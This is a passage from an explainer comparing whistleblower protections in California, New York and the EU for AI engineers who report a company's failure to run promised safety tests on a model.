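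Reporting to the Attorney General first doesn't give the engineer the right to go to the press. Even if the Attorney General did nothing for a year, US law would give her no clear protection for calling a reporter. An engineer in Paris who reported a violation of the AI Act to the authorities could usually go public if they took no appropriate action within three months.

The result also changes if the company never promised to run the test. The Californian engineer would then have to show a catastrophic risk, which is difficult without the test that would show how dangerous the model is. A colleague in New York could report the same failure to test under section 740 if she reasonably believed it posed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but she would normally have to tell her supervisor first.
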